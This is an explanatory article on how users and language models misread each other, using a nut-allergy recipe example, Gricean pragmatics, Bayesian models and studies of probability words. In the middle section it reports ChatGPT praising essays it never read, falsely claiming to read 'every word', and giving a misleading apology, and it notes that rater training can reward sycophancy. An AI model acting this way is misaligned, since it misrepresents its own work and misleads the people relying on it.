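# Unnoticed misunderstandings between people and language models

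## What is a pragmatic misreading, and when does it go unnoticed?

A pragmatic misreading is a wrong inference about what someone meant, made by someone who heard or read the words correctly. The name comes from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people convey more than their sentences literally say. People misread one another this way all the time and often sort it out within a turn or two. They now bring the same habits to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model can misinterpret a user's request, and a user can read a meaning into the model's answer that nothing behind it supports.

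In this invented exchange, a user and a model each misread the other. Ruth is cooking for a choir supper. She pastes her korma recipe into a chatbot, asks for quantities for thirty people, and adds, "It'd be lovely if it could be nut-free." She means that the dish must contain no nuts, because two of the singers have severe nut allergies, but she doesn't mention the allergies. Her sentence literally expresses a wish, and the model treats it as one. It removes the ground almonds and the cashew garnish but keeps the jar of korma paste, which in some brands contains cashews, and it doesn't advise her to check the label. Ruth sees no warning and concludes that everything on the list is safe. Then she writes, "Now that the nuts are out, how long will the leftovers keep?" The model answers that they will keep for three days in the fridge, and she thanks it and goes shopping.

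### Meaning more than the words say

Ruth inferred something false from replies in which every sentence could be true. The standard account of such inferences comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he started from the observation that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Under his cooperative principle, speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Four groups of maxims make this more specific. Under Quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. Under Quality, they should say only what they believe to be true and have evidence for. Relation has a single maxim, to be relevant, and Manner covers clarity, including brevity and order.

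Listeners who assume that the speaker is cooperating can use these rules to work out things the speaker never said. Grice called something conveyed in this way an implicature.

Suppose a burglar's partner asks, "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the burglar replies, "I wore gloves." Nothing in the reply means "no". Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature gets there as follows:

1. The burglar has met a yes-or-no question with a statement about clothing. Taken by itself, that breaks the maxim of Relation.
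2. The partner has no reason to think that the burglar has stopped cooperating, and so looks for a reading on which the remark is relevant.
3. Both of them know that gloves prevent fingerprints. If the burglar believes he left none and is giving the reason, the remark answers the question.
4. The burglar can expect his partner to see this, and has done nothing to head it off.
5. So the burglar meant that he left no fingerprints.

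The conclusion does not follow logically from the words, and the burglar could cancel it without contradicting himself by saying "I wore gloves, but they tore." Similarly, in Grice's own example, a driver says he is low on petrol, and a passer-by mentions a station around the corner. The passer-by implies that the station is open, unless he adds that he doesn't know whether it is.

Indirect answers are common. Korde and Resnik, in *On the Dangers of Naïve Replication*, cite a count in which such answers made up 27 percent of question-and-answer exchanges. They expect people to rely on chatbots to understand indirect meanings, even without intending to, because people are used to talking this way.

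Ruth relied on the maxim of Quantity when she inferred from the missing warning that there was nothing to warn her about. A friend who knew that korma paste can contain cashews, and that she wanted none, would have mentioned it. This is good reasoning about a knowledgeable friend, but it assumes that the writer considered the paste and chose not to mention it. A language model may have left out the warning without considering the paste at all.

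Ruth would probably not remember having reasoned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people draw implicatures constantly and are mostly unaware of it, so the numbered steps above reconstruct how a listener could justify a conclusion and do not describe conscious thought. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson find Grice's maxims too vague. Their relevance theory replaces the maxims with a more general principle, that a listener accepts the first accessible interpretation that seems relevant enough. On either account, Ruth quickly reaches the reassuring reading and then has no reason to look for another.

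### Disguised requests and unstated assumptions

The model misunderstood what Ruth was doing with her words. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026), a synthesis of research from nine fields, explains such errors using the theory of speech acts, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed in books published in 1962 and 1969. A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as requesting, warning or promising, and a listener can hear the words perfectly but mistake the act. The theory distinguishes the words and their literal content (the locutionary act) from what the speaker does by saying them (the illocutionary act) and from their effect on the listener (the perlocutionary effect).

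Indirect requests are prone to this mistake because they have the grammatical form of a different act. "Could you close the door?" is a question in form, but the usual response is to close the door. People phrase requests this way partly out of politeness, to protect both sides' face, or public self-image. Ruth phrased her instruction as a remark about what would be lovely. If the model had treated it only as a remark, it would have left the recipe alone, and she would have noticed at once. Instead, it treated the remark as a request but misjudged its strength. The reply looked like compliance because it removed the almonds.

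Her second message introduced a different problem. A presupposition is something an utterance takes for granted, as "When did you stop smoking?" takes for granted that you used to smoke. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) describes presupposing something as treating it as background that everyone in the conversation already shares. Often they don't already share it. In Stalnaker's example, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob has never heard of a sister, but he doesn't object, and from then on both treat the sister's existence as settled. The philosopher David Lewis named this accommodation. His rule is that when someone says something that requires a presupposition not yet in place, the presupposition normally comes into being at once.

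Accommodation has limits. If a daughter mentions to her father that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle, and she has never told him she was engaged, he will probably interrupt. According to Stalnaker, when accommodation does work smoothly, it is because the listener has good reason to trust the speaker on the point, as Alice can be trusted to know whether she has a sister.

Ruth does not know whether the jar contains cashews. When she said "Now that the nuts are out", she treated their absence as an established fact, and the model answered her question about leftovers without comment, which looks like accommodation. But she had based the assumption only on the ingredient list in the model's own earlier reply, and neither she nor the model had checked the assumption.

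### Common ground, grounding and repair

Both of Ruth's messages relied on information she assumed the model shared. Common ground is the knowledge that both sides believe they share and believe the other also regards as shared. The psychologist Herbert Clark illustrates the second condition in his encyclopedia entry *Common Ground* (2025) with two friends in London, Ken and Maggy, who want to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to meet there and also believe that they both expect it, or neither has a reason to set out.

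Clark divides common ground into a personal part, which people build through shared experiences, and a communal part, which they can assume because they belong to the same community, such as dentists, skiers or Californians. He argues that chatbots have little of either. They have no childhood or home town, and the only community they share with an English-speaking user is that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist will wonder whether to discuss leptons with one as with a colleague. Current models can discuss leptons at length, so the argument is more persuasive about what users can assume than about what models can produce. Ruth could have got a correct paragraph on allergens in curry paste by asking for one, but she could not see whether the chatbot had used any of that information in the recipe.

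People check their common ground as they talk, a process that Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call grounding. In a recorded conversation they cite, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies, "Have a car?" and answers no only after Alan says, "Yeah." By their account, Alan had at first uttered a question but not yet succeeded in asking it, because a contribution is complete only when both people believe that the listener has understood it well enough for current purposes. That standard depends on what is at stake, so someone taking down a telephone number repeats the digits, while someone hearing gossip may only nod.

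Speakers look for positive signs that they were understood, and a common one is a reply that fits what they said. A reply that doesn't fit reveals the misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers routine that Clark and Brennan quote, Groucho tells Chico, "I want you to meet Mr. Jones," and Chico asks where he should meet him. Chico's question makes sense only on the wrong reading of Groucho's sentence.

Speakers can then use repair, which means noticing and fixing trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks distinguished the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. A listener may start one by saying "Huh?" or "Who?" or by repeating the puzzling word, and the speaker usually completes it. More often, speakers notice the trouble themselves, usually before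 their turn is over. They can also notice it after the listener responds. In one recording, Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach begins pointing. She can tell from his response what he thought she was asking about, and she corrects him: "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads."

Ruth could have corrected the model at the same point as Annie, in her message about the leftovers. But a shortened list of ingredients suits both a cook who would prefer no nuts and one who must avoid them, so she couldn't tell from the reply which one the model had catered for. A misreading stays hidden when the next turn fits both the intended meaning and the mistaken one. Ruth's question about the leftovers was ambiguous too, because it could have come from someone who had checked the jar or someone who had not.

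So the absence of repair is only weak evidence that the parties understood each other. Schegloff and colleagues found that speakers sometimes make repairs where there is no audible error, and sometimes leave audible errors unrepaired. The medium also matters, because a face-to-face listener can look puzzled while the speaker is still talking. In the typed conversations that Clark and Brennan describe, the parties cannot see or hear each other, and even an "okay" is harder to send at the right moment. A chat window has the same restrictions, though Ruth can scroll up and reread the recipe if something prompts her to.

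### What a misreading is not

A pragmatic misreading often leads to a false belief, but so do several other failures that need different remedies. If the chatbot had told Ruth that leftover korma keeps for three weeks, that would have been a factual error. She would have understood the reply correctly, but the reply itself would have been false. A hallucination is model output with no basis in fact or in the material the model was given, such as a citation to a food-safety regulation that does not exist. A fact-checker can find both kinds of error in the text, but could approve every line of Ruth's recipe because the claim that the paste is safe appears nowhere in it.

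Deception requires an intention to mislead. A shopkeeper who knows that the jar contains cashews, and keeps quiet to make the sale, wants the customer to draw the conclusion she draws, so in a sense she has understood him. Abbaschian therefore excludes deception from his definition of misunderstanding, except where the listener also misreads the deceptive intent. Successful lying even depends on successful communication, since, as Stalnaker observes, the information needed to interpret a lie must be common ground between the liar and the listener.

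Abbaschian also excludes disagreement, where the listener understands a message and rejects it. Ambiguity alone does not qualify either, because it is a property of the wording. It produces a misunderstanding only when a listener chooses a sense the speaker did not intend.

These categories can occur together in a single conversation. A hallucinated fact can carry an implicature, and when a user mistakes a model's wrong guess for a considered judgement, the conversation contains both an error and a misreading.

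### When a misunderstanding goes undetected

Abbaschian defines a misunderstanding as a divergence between what a speaker was trying to get across and what the listener took from it, and counts it only when it is large enough to matter. In his notation M is the intended meaning, M̂ the reconstructed one, and d a measure of the distance between them. A misunderstanding exists when

d(M, M̂) ≥ τ

where the threshold τ is the point at which the listener would act differently, commit to something different or draw a different conclusion. With no allergic singers, Ruth's wish and the model's reading of it would still differ slightly, but the same recipe would serve and the threshold would stand uncrossed. The allergies raise the stakes without changing a word of the exchange.

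A misunderstanding is undetected when it crosses the threshold and neither side recognises it. If someone does detect it, they may or may not resolve it. Abbaschian sets a separate threshold for detection, which applies to the probability that something has gone wrong, judged from everything visible in the conversation so far. In Ruth's case, the divergence is serious but there is almost no visible evidence of it. A more serious error can be harder to catch than a less serious one. If the chatbot had returned a recipe for peanut brittle, she would have corrected it within seconds.

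The worst case in his paper is a misunderstanding between an airline captain and an air traffic controller in fog at Tenerife on 27 March 1977. The captain radioed that his aircraft was "now at takeoff", meaning that it had begun its takeoff run. The controller thought he meant it was waiting at the takeoff point. The radio conversation continued without clearing this up, and the aircraft struck another on the runway, killing 583 people.

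The definition needs some adjustment for a model's answers, because it refers to what a speaker sought to communicate, and whether a language model seeks to communicate anything is an open question. The original definition works for Ruth's request, since she had an intention and the model's output departed from it. For the model's reply, it is more practical to compare what she concluded with what, if anything, in the production of that reply supported her conclusion. If no step in generating the recipe bore on whether the paste was safe, she had no basis for feeling reassured, whether or not models have intentions.

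Abbaschian sorts the causes of misunderstanding into eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly create a divergence, two mainly amplify an existing one, and one determines whether anyone detects it.

| Role | Mechanism | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generates | Intent underspecification | The speaker starts before settling what they mean |
| Generates | Common-ground overestimation | Someone treats knowledge as shared when it is not |
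| Generates | Perspective-taking failure | Someone has information about the other's viewpoint and does not use it |
| Generates | Encoding ambiguity | The wording allows several readings and the listener picks the wrong one |
| Generates | Referential misalignment | The same expression leads the two sides to different things |
| Generates | Presupposition mismatch | The utterance takes for granted something the listener does not hold |
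| Generates | Pragmatic inference failure | The listener works out the wrong implied meaning |
| Generates | Illocutionary force mismatch | The listener mistakes one speech act for another |
| Amplifies | Channel and medium distortion | The medium removes, delays or alters what the listener needs |
| Amplifies | Attributional distortion | The listener blames character for what circumstances explain |
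| Governs detection | Repair failure | Nobody does the checking that would expose the divergence |

Pragmatic misreadings are mostly pragmatic inference failures and illocutionary force mismatches, and presupposition mismatch is closely related. The scheme is useful in practice because of its last row. Clearer writing can reduce the number of divergences without helping anyone notice the rest. An assistant that regularly reads requests back to the user can catch divergences, even if just as many occur. A more fluent assistant could therefore cause fewer misunderstandings while a larger share of them go unnoticed.

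This is a conceptual synthesis and doesn't measure how often any of this happens. The roles are assigned on theoretical grounds, so having eight generating mechanisms and two amplifying ones doesn't show which kind is more frequent. The distance d has no worked-out definition, so the formula states the idea precisely, but researchers can't yet compute it. Abbaschian tried the scheme on nine cases, three documented and six constructed or stylised. He coded all nine himself, and other coders might well disagree. For example, the model's error about the nuts looks like illocutionary force mismatch, because the model took a requirement for a wish. But it could also be common-ground overestimation, because Ruth never mentioned the allergies, and Abbaschian uses that category for a similar case in which a doctor handing over a patient leaves out a suspected internal bleed.

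Researchers usually learn of a misunderstanding because someone corrected it, so they have the most evidence about the cases that did the least harm. Abbaschian acknowledges that to find a misunderstanding both sides missed, a researcher needs a record of the exchange and an independent standard of what the speaker meant. The transcript of Ruth's conversation would supply the record, but it contains only a request, a recipe, a question, an answer and a thank-you, with no mention of the allergies.

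## Can people read between the lines of a model's answer as they do with a person's?

If a friend had given Ruth the recipe without a warning about the korma paste, the friend would have implied that the paste was safe. Ruth drew the same conclusion from the chatbot's recipe. Philosophers of language disagree about whether a chatbot can imply anything, because they disagree about what a speaker must have in mind to do so. Whether Ruth had good grounds for her conclusion is partly a separate question, since people learn from many sources that don't intend to communicate anything.

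### What it takes to imply something

Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, breaks Grice's account of implicature into three conditions. By uttering one thing, a speaker implies another when:

1. the listener presumes that the speaker is being cooperative and following the maxims;
2. to keep up that presumption, the listener has to suppose that the speaker believes the further thing;
3. the speaker believes that the listener can work this out.

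Ruth can meet the first two conditions on her own. She assumed the chatbot was helping her, and a helpful source that gave no warning would have to think the paste was safe. The third condition requires the chatbot to believe something about her reasoning. If language models have no beliefs, the chatbot implied nothing. But Ruth can't observe whether even a friend meets the third condition, so the two cases look the same to her.

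The conditions also cause trouble when a person tries to imply something to a chatbot. In June 2023 Connolly told a chatbot, set up to discuss the film *The Tree of Life*, about being delighted when the credits started rolling. Its replies suited someone who had disliked the film. But on a strict reading of Grice's account, Connolly had implied nothing either, because the account requires a listener who presumes and supposes things. By the same reasoning, Ruth never implied to the chatbot that nuts were forbidden. Connolly treats this as a problem for the theory, because conversations with chatbots proceed much as if both sides could imply things.

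The main reason for denying that models have the required intentions is how developers build them. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then commonly adjust it using people's ratings of sample answers. They train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, and train the language model to produce answers that score well. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, point out that a reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that it will consistently give higher scores to those that convey one particular fact. Its scores also reflect the pooled preferences of past raters, who knew nothing of Ruth. Grice required something much more specific, an intention to change the listener's mind by getting the listener to recognise that very intention.

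People may not be so different from models. Piwek, in *Conversational large language models are speakers*, notes that the intentions people report are typically rationalisations after the fact, and asks whether training might give models implicit intentions. This fairly challenges anyone who thinks the answer is obvious. But Ruth would need to know whether the chatbot had an intention about the paste, and a general capacity for intentions wouldn't show that it did.

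### Where the meaning might come from

Stone and Stojnić describe the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true: chatbot output is meaningful, output is meaningful only if someone or something intended to communicate by it, and chatbots have no such intentions.

Emily Bender and colleagues reject the claim that model output is meaningful. In their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which Stone and Stojnić quote, they call the reader's grasp of implicit meaning "an illusion arising from our singular human understanding of language". Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue this more fully in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she has in mind determines whether she is talking about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. They extend the point to pronouns, to words like "tall", and eventually to all words, because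 any mark could belong to many possible languages. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence, it would be about neither kind of bat. A passer-by would still read it by pretending that a competent English speaker had written it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning, and they think it is the only kind of meaning model output has.

This view, on which readers supply meaning wherever they see words, easily explains why users draw inferences from chatbots. Oddly, it also implies that a reader can't strictly misunderstand a chatbot, because there is no intended meaning to miss. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats and a reader thinks of cricket, the reader has only picked an unhelpful interpretation. On this view, the sensible policy is to pick the interpretation with the greatest expected gain in knowledge. That works for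 bats because everyone knows that cricket bats are not mammals. But Ruth doesn't know how likely it is that the recipe would be true if read as an assurance, so she can't work out the expected gain from reading it that way.

Stone and Stojnić reject the second claim, that meaning requires intention. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but accidentally sends the message to a nurse. A nurse who then tests the patient can fairly claim to have followed instructions. Similarly, someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false. On their view, a chatbot's sentences have their ordinary meanings, just as a chess program's outputs count as chess moves even though the program isn't intentionally following the rules.

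This makes it possible to call a chatbot's statements false, which critics of chatbots need to do. It also allows for some reading between the lines. If someone writes that John took a train to Istanbul and adds that he has family there, readers infer that the family explains the trip. Stone and Stojnić treat such connections as part of the conventions of language, so they would hold in a chatbot's output too. But they leave open whether the chatbot itself means anything. Ruth also based her inference on a missing sentence, and it is hard to see what convention of English could give that absence a meaning.

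Reading between the lines of a model's answer can give a person a false idea that the answer never quite stated. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised pieces it had never retrieved and, when she grew suspicious, falsely replied that it was reading "every word". Later it produced an apology, explaining that it could usually open posts on the website Medium but had been unable to retrieve an essay on Substack. A reader would naturally infer that it had at least read her Medium essays, but it hadn't read those either.

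Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third claim. They hold that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent", with beliefs and desires. They argue that people already make sense of chatbots by attributing such states to them, and do so reliably enough that philosophers should hesitate to overrule these attributions. Stone and Stojnić object that this doesn't explain what a chatbot's communicative intention would be. Connolly takes a more cautious proposal from the philosopher Fintan Mallory: users knowingly make believe, responding to chatbots as though the chatbots were making assertions.

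Either proposal could describe how Ruth talked to the chatbot, but neither would justify her conclusion. Even a friend, who certainly has beliefs, would have had no belief about the paste to convey if they had never thought about it. Make-believe is harmless only while it stays inside the game, and Ruth relied on her conclusion when she went shopping.

Other philosophers would change the theory. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel replace intentions with objectives, which an entity might have without being conscious. Connolly finds this promising for some speech acts, but notes that it doesn't explain implicature, because their objectives leave out the speaker's thoughts about the listener's reasoning. Another revision removes the speaker's mind altogether. Bianchi (2013), in *Writing Letters in the Age of Grice*, discusses scholars who treat implicatures as inferences that the text licenses, whatever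 the speaker intended. Bianchi doesn't find unintended implicatures persuasive, but the idea would suit chatbots well, because the recipe could then imply that the paste was safe without anyone having meant it. That might affect whom to blame if a singer fell ill, but it wouldn't make the paste any less dangerous.

In *Pragmatics beyond humans*, Gvoždiak (2025) argues that Grice's framework relies on assumptions about human speakers, and that probabilistic theories fit predictive systems better. Such theories also let us ask whether Ruth's inference was reliable without settling what the chatbot meant. A barometer doesn't mean anything by its reading, but people rely on it because the reading changes with the weather. Likewise, Ruth can rely on a missing warning only if the chatbot would probably have given one had the paste been dangerous.

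### Reasoning back from what a speaker would have said

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into arithmetic. In their approach, the rational speech act model, a listener considers each possible state of the world and asks how likely a helpful speaker would be to choose these words if that state were the real one. The listener also takes into account how likely each state was beforehand. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

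P(state | words) ∝ P(words | state) × P(state)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The listener calculates the right-hand side for every state, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, illustrate the model with three faces. One has glasses and a hat, one has only glasses, and one has neither. A speaker says, "My friend has glasses," when the only alternative was "My friend has a hat." If the three faces are equally likely beforehand, the calculation runs as follows:

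1. A listener who takes words literally hears "glasses" and gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. On hearing "hat", this listener would be certain of the face with both.
2. The speaker chooses words in proportion to how well they would guide the literal listener. For a friend with both, "hat" scores 1 and "glasses" scores 1/2, so she says "glasses" only a third of the time. For a friend with only glasses, she always says "glasses".
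3. A listener who reasons about this speaker hears "glasses" and compares 1 with 1/3. The friend therefore has only glasses with a probability of 3/4.

The model's parameter α sets how strictly the speaker favours the most helpful words. The calculation above uses α = 1. With α = 2, the probability in the last step rises from 3/4 to 5/6. The listener draws a stronger conclusion from the same sentence and faces because he assumes the speaker chooses words more carefully.

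Frank and Goodman tested the model by showing people small sets of shapes. They asked 206 people to bet on which word a speaker would use for a particular shape, and 263 others to bet on which shape a speaker meant by a particular word. A third group guessed which shape an unknown word referred to, which measured how much each shape stood out beforehand. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the listeners' average bets (r = 0.99), and the correlation was still strong without the predictions of 0 and 100 (r = 0.87). These were averages from a game with very few words and objects, so they are better evidence for the general pattern of reasoning than for what any one person does in conversation. Goodman and Frank also caution that the model describes listeners' "perhaps optimistic" assumptions about speakers, and that how rationally speakers behave is a separate question.

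Listeners can adjust those assumptions. "Some of the letters had cheques inside" usually suggests that not all of them did, but the suggestion is weaker if the speaker hasn't opened every letter. In *Knowledge and Implicature*, Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) explain this with a model in which listeners reason about what the speaker knows. In the experiment (summarised by Goodman and Frank), people's interpretations varied with the speaker's access to the letters, as that model predicted. However, the participants knew whether the speaker had looked inside the letters.

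### The same silence from an expert and from a model

The rule that Ruth would apply to a friend can mislead her when she applies it to a chatbot. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 20 percent of dishes like hers contain a hidden danger. A careful expert fails to mention a real danger 5 percent of the time, and a model fails to mention it 60 percent of the time. When there is no danger, neither gives a warning. For 1,000 dishes, that gives:

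| Source | Dangers mentioned | Dangers not mentioned | Safe dishes, no warning | Chance of danger when there is no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 190 | 10 | 800 | 10 / 810 ≈ 1.2% |
| Model | 80 | 120 | 800 | 120 / 920 ≈ 13% |

In terms of Bayes' rule, the calculation for the model is:

P(danger | silence) = (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.13

A user who applies the expert's figure to the model underestimates the danger by a factor of about ten. Her reasoning is valid and would work well with the expert, but she overestimates how often the model would have warned her.

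The model's silence still lowers the chance of danger from 20 percent to 13. But the example generously assumes that the model never gives a false alarm. If it also warned about a fifth of the safe dishes, the chance of danger when it is silent would rise to about 16 percent, because it would be silent about fewer safe dishes.

A person's failure to give a warning is informative if they would have considered giving one. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes reasoning about such alternatives, the other things a speaker might have said, as central to interpretation. In the paper's experiments, language models reliably proposed suitable alternatives when asked, but this doesn't show that a model considers a warning unprompted while writing a recipe. If the chatbot had looked up the paste's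 ingredients first, its silence would have been better evidence, whether or not it has intentions.

Praise works the same way. A discerning editor's praise is informative because the editor would have been less enthusiastic about a weaker essay. ChatGPT praised Guinzburg's essays without having retrieved them, so their quality could not have affected the praise. The praise was equally likely whether the essays were good or bad, so by Bayes' rule it should not have changed her confidence in them.

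Ruth could allow for not knowing what kind of source she is dealing with. Goodman and Frank describe an extension of the model in which the listener infers the type of speaker and the state of the world together. Suppose she thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be as careful as the expert or as careless as the model in the table. The chance of danger after silence is then about 7.5 percent. The silence raises her probability that the chatbot is careless only from 50 percent to 53 percent, because both kinds of source are silent about most dishes.

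### Why the inference so often works

Models learn from text that people wrote for one another, and then from raters who generally prefer helpful answers, so they can often follow Grice's maxims whether or not they intend anything. Stone and Stojnić observe that ChatGPT's replies are organised like human conversation, with answers that fit the questions and corrections that respond to objections. They also recount how the columnist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one. Anyone reading such a list would assume that the camps were relevant to the request, and in his case that assumption was correct. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), some leading models also come close to human performance on selected tests of understanding implicatures, but a model can understand implicatures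 without giving answers from which users can safely infer more than it states.

Training on human ratings can also make answers less likely to follow the maxims. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that raters often prefer a response that convincingly supports a mistaken user to one that disappoints them. A rater comparing two tidy recipes might similarly overlook a missing line about checking the label, and the training would then do little to discourage the omission. To replace the invented 60 percent with a real figure, someone would have to establish independently, for a set of answers, which dangers deserved a mention.

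Even though the model misses 60 percent of dangers, 800 of its 920 silent answers concern safe dishes. A user who always took silence to mean safety would be right 87 percent of the time, and she wouldn't discover every exception, since a dish containing cashews harms nobody if none of the guests is allergic. Suppose developers improve the model until it misses only one danger in five. About one silent answer in 21 would then concern a dangerous dish, compared with one in eight before. That is still about four times the expert's rate, but the user would have far fewer bad experiences from which to learn that she should check the label.

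## What do users wrongly infer from how an answer is worded?

A missing warning misled Ruth, but the words in an answer can also mislead people, because readers treat confident phrasing, detail or a list of links as evidence of how well supported the answer is. They may misread the answer or trust it too much. Suppose a chatbot tells a gardener that frost is "unlikely" tonight. If she takes this to mean a 5 percent chance, while the model uses the word for chances nearer 25 percent, she has misread it. If she correctly takes it to mean 25 percent, but the model has overlooked a cold front and the real chance is 60 percent, she has understood the answer and trusted it too much. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called over-reliance. In both cases she leaves her tomatoes uncovered, so recording only what people do in an experiment doesn't show which error they made.

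### What "likely" means to people and to models

Sherman Kent of the CIA was the first to study systematically which percentages people attach to words such as "probable". Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024) put the same question to language models in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, since published in *npj Complexity*. They took 17 phrases, from "almost certain" to "almost no chance", to which 123 people had assigned percentages in an earlier survey. They put the phrases into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked each model how probable the event was. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two Llama 2 models and Baidu's ERNIE-4.0, which was trained mainly on Chinese text.

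People and GPT-4 gave the same median answer for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Their medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 points apart for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". GPT-4 differed significantly from people on 12 of the 17 phrases and GPT-3.5 on 11. Ballon's *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, a university news article about the published version, gives the number as 13. Ballon writes that people take "likely" to mean roughly two-thirds, while GPT-4 often puts it closer to four-fifths.

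Kejriwal (2026), in *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem*, adds that models and people diverge sharply on "maybe". But "maybe" was not among the 17 phrases and appeared only as an answer option in a second experiment, which had no human comparison group. In that experiment, GPT-4 saw 20 measurements and chose the phrase that best described the chance of the next one falling within a given range. It did better than chance on all four measures of consistency, but well below a perfect score on most of them. It scored almost perfectly on one only because it kept choosing the same phrase when the questions changed.

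The second experiment is closer to an ordinary chat, in which the user reads a word that the model chose. The comparison with people tested how a model interprets a word in somebody else's sentence, and a model that interprets "likely" as 80 percent won't necessarily write "likely" when the evidence supports 80 percent.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with percentages pooled from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but tended to give higher percentages. Across "likely" and "unlikely", the models averaged about five points higher than people. Tang and colleagues found a larger gap for GPT-4, but the two studies used different prompts and different human data, so the smaller gap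 may not be due to the newer models. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51 percent for models and 37 percent for people. The human average describes few individuals, because some people take "possible" to mean almost no chance and others take it to mean about even.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average. The much smaller GPT-5.4 nano was off by 27 points, slightly worse than if it had answered "50" every time.

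If models use these words in their answers the way they interpret them in tests, someone who reads that side effects are "unlikely" will assume a lower risk than the model's figure. As Petridis and colleagues point out, this misunderstanding of the word could happen even if the model's estimates were perfectly accurate. It can also make people trust a model too little, if they take a word to mean 65 percent when the model's figure is an accurate 80 percent.

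Both studies compare two sets of percentages, but neither tested whether readers make this mistake. A model also may not have one stable percentage per word. Belem and colleagues, whose work Petridis and colleagues summarise, found that models give the same phrase a higher percentage when it accompanies a statement they treat as true, and that people do this too, but much less.

### Confident wording and long answers

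An answer with no probability word in it also suggests a degree of confidence. Someone who says only "The answer is velocity" is presumably sure, because a cooperative speaker with doubts would mention them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers' impressions match the model's confidence. For multiple-choice questions, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, then had it write an explanation for the most probable one. Participants saw the question and the explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. For trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true".

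They then picked pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect, and calculated how often the correct one had the higher confidence score. Guessing would give 0.5, and always scoring the correct answer higher would give 1.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

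The model's internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but its explanations conveyed very little of it. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at telling which answers to doubt.

On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers measured such mismatches by sorting the estimates into bands and comparing each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

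calibration error = Σ (share of answers in band) × |average confidence − accuracy|

If readers gave 90 percent to a group of answers and only 60 percent were right, that group would add 30 points to the total, weighted by its share of all the answers. However, the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models got only about half of the multiple-choice questions right. A reader who expected the models to perform as usual would have been too confident even after understanding the wording correctly. The choice of questions does not so easily explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

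In a second set of experiments, the researchers instructed the models to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. Readers were less confident in answers that expressed more doubt. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people interpret verbal signs of uncertainty appropriately, and readers did understand what the words mean. But each question appeared about equally often with each level of doubt, whatever the model's internal probability. If readers took "I am not sure" as a report on that particular answer, they were mistaken, because the researchers had chosen the phrase. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

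In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a simulated trivia task to measure how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. People relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 percent of the time and on those that began "I am certain it's" 96 percent of the time. They relied on the almost neutral "I would answer it's" 68 percent of the time, the same as for "I'm fairly sure it's". This suggests that people read an unhedged answer as fairly confident. All the percentages are multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 judgements per phrase, and small differences mean little.

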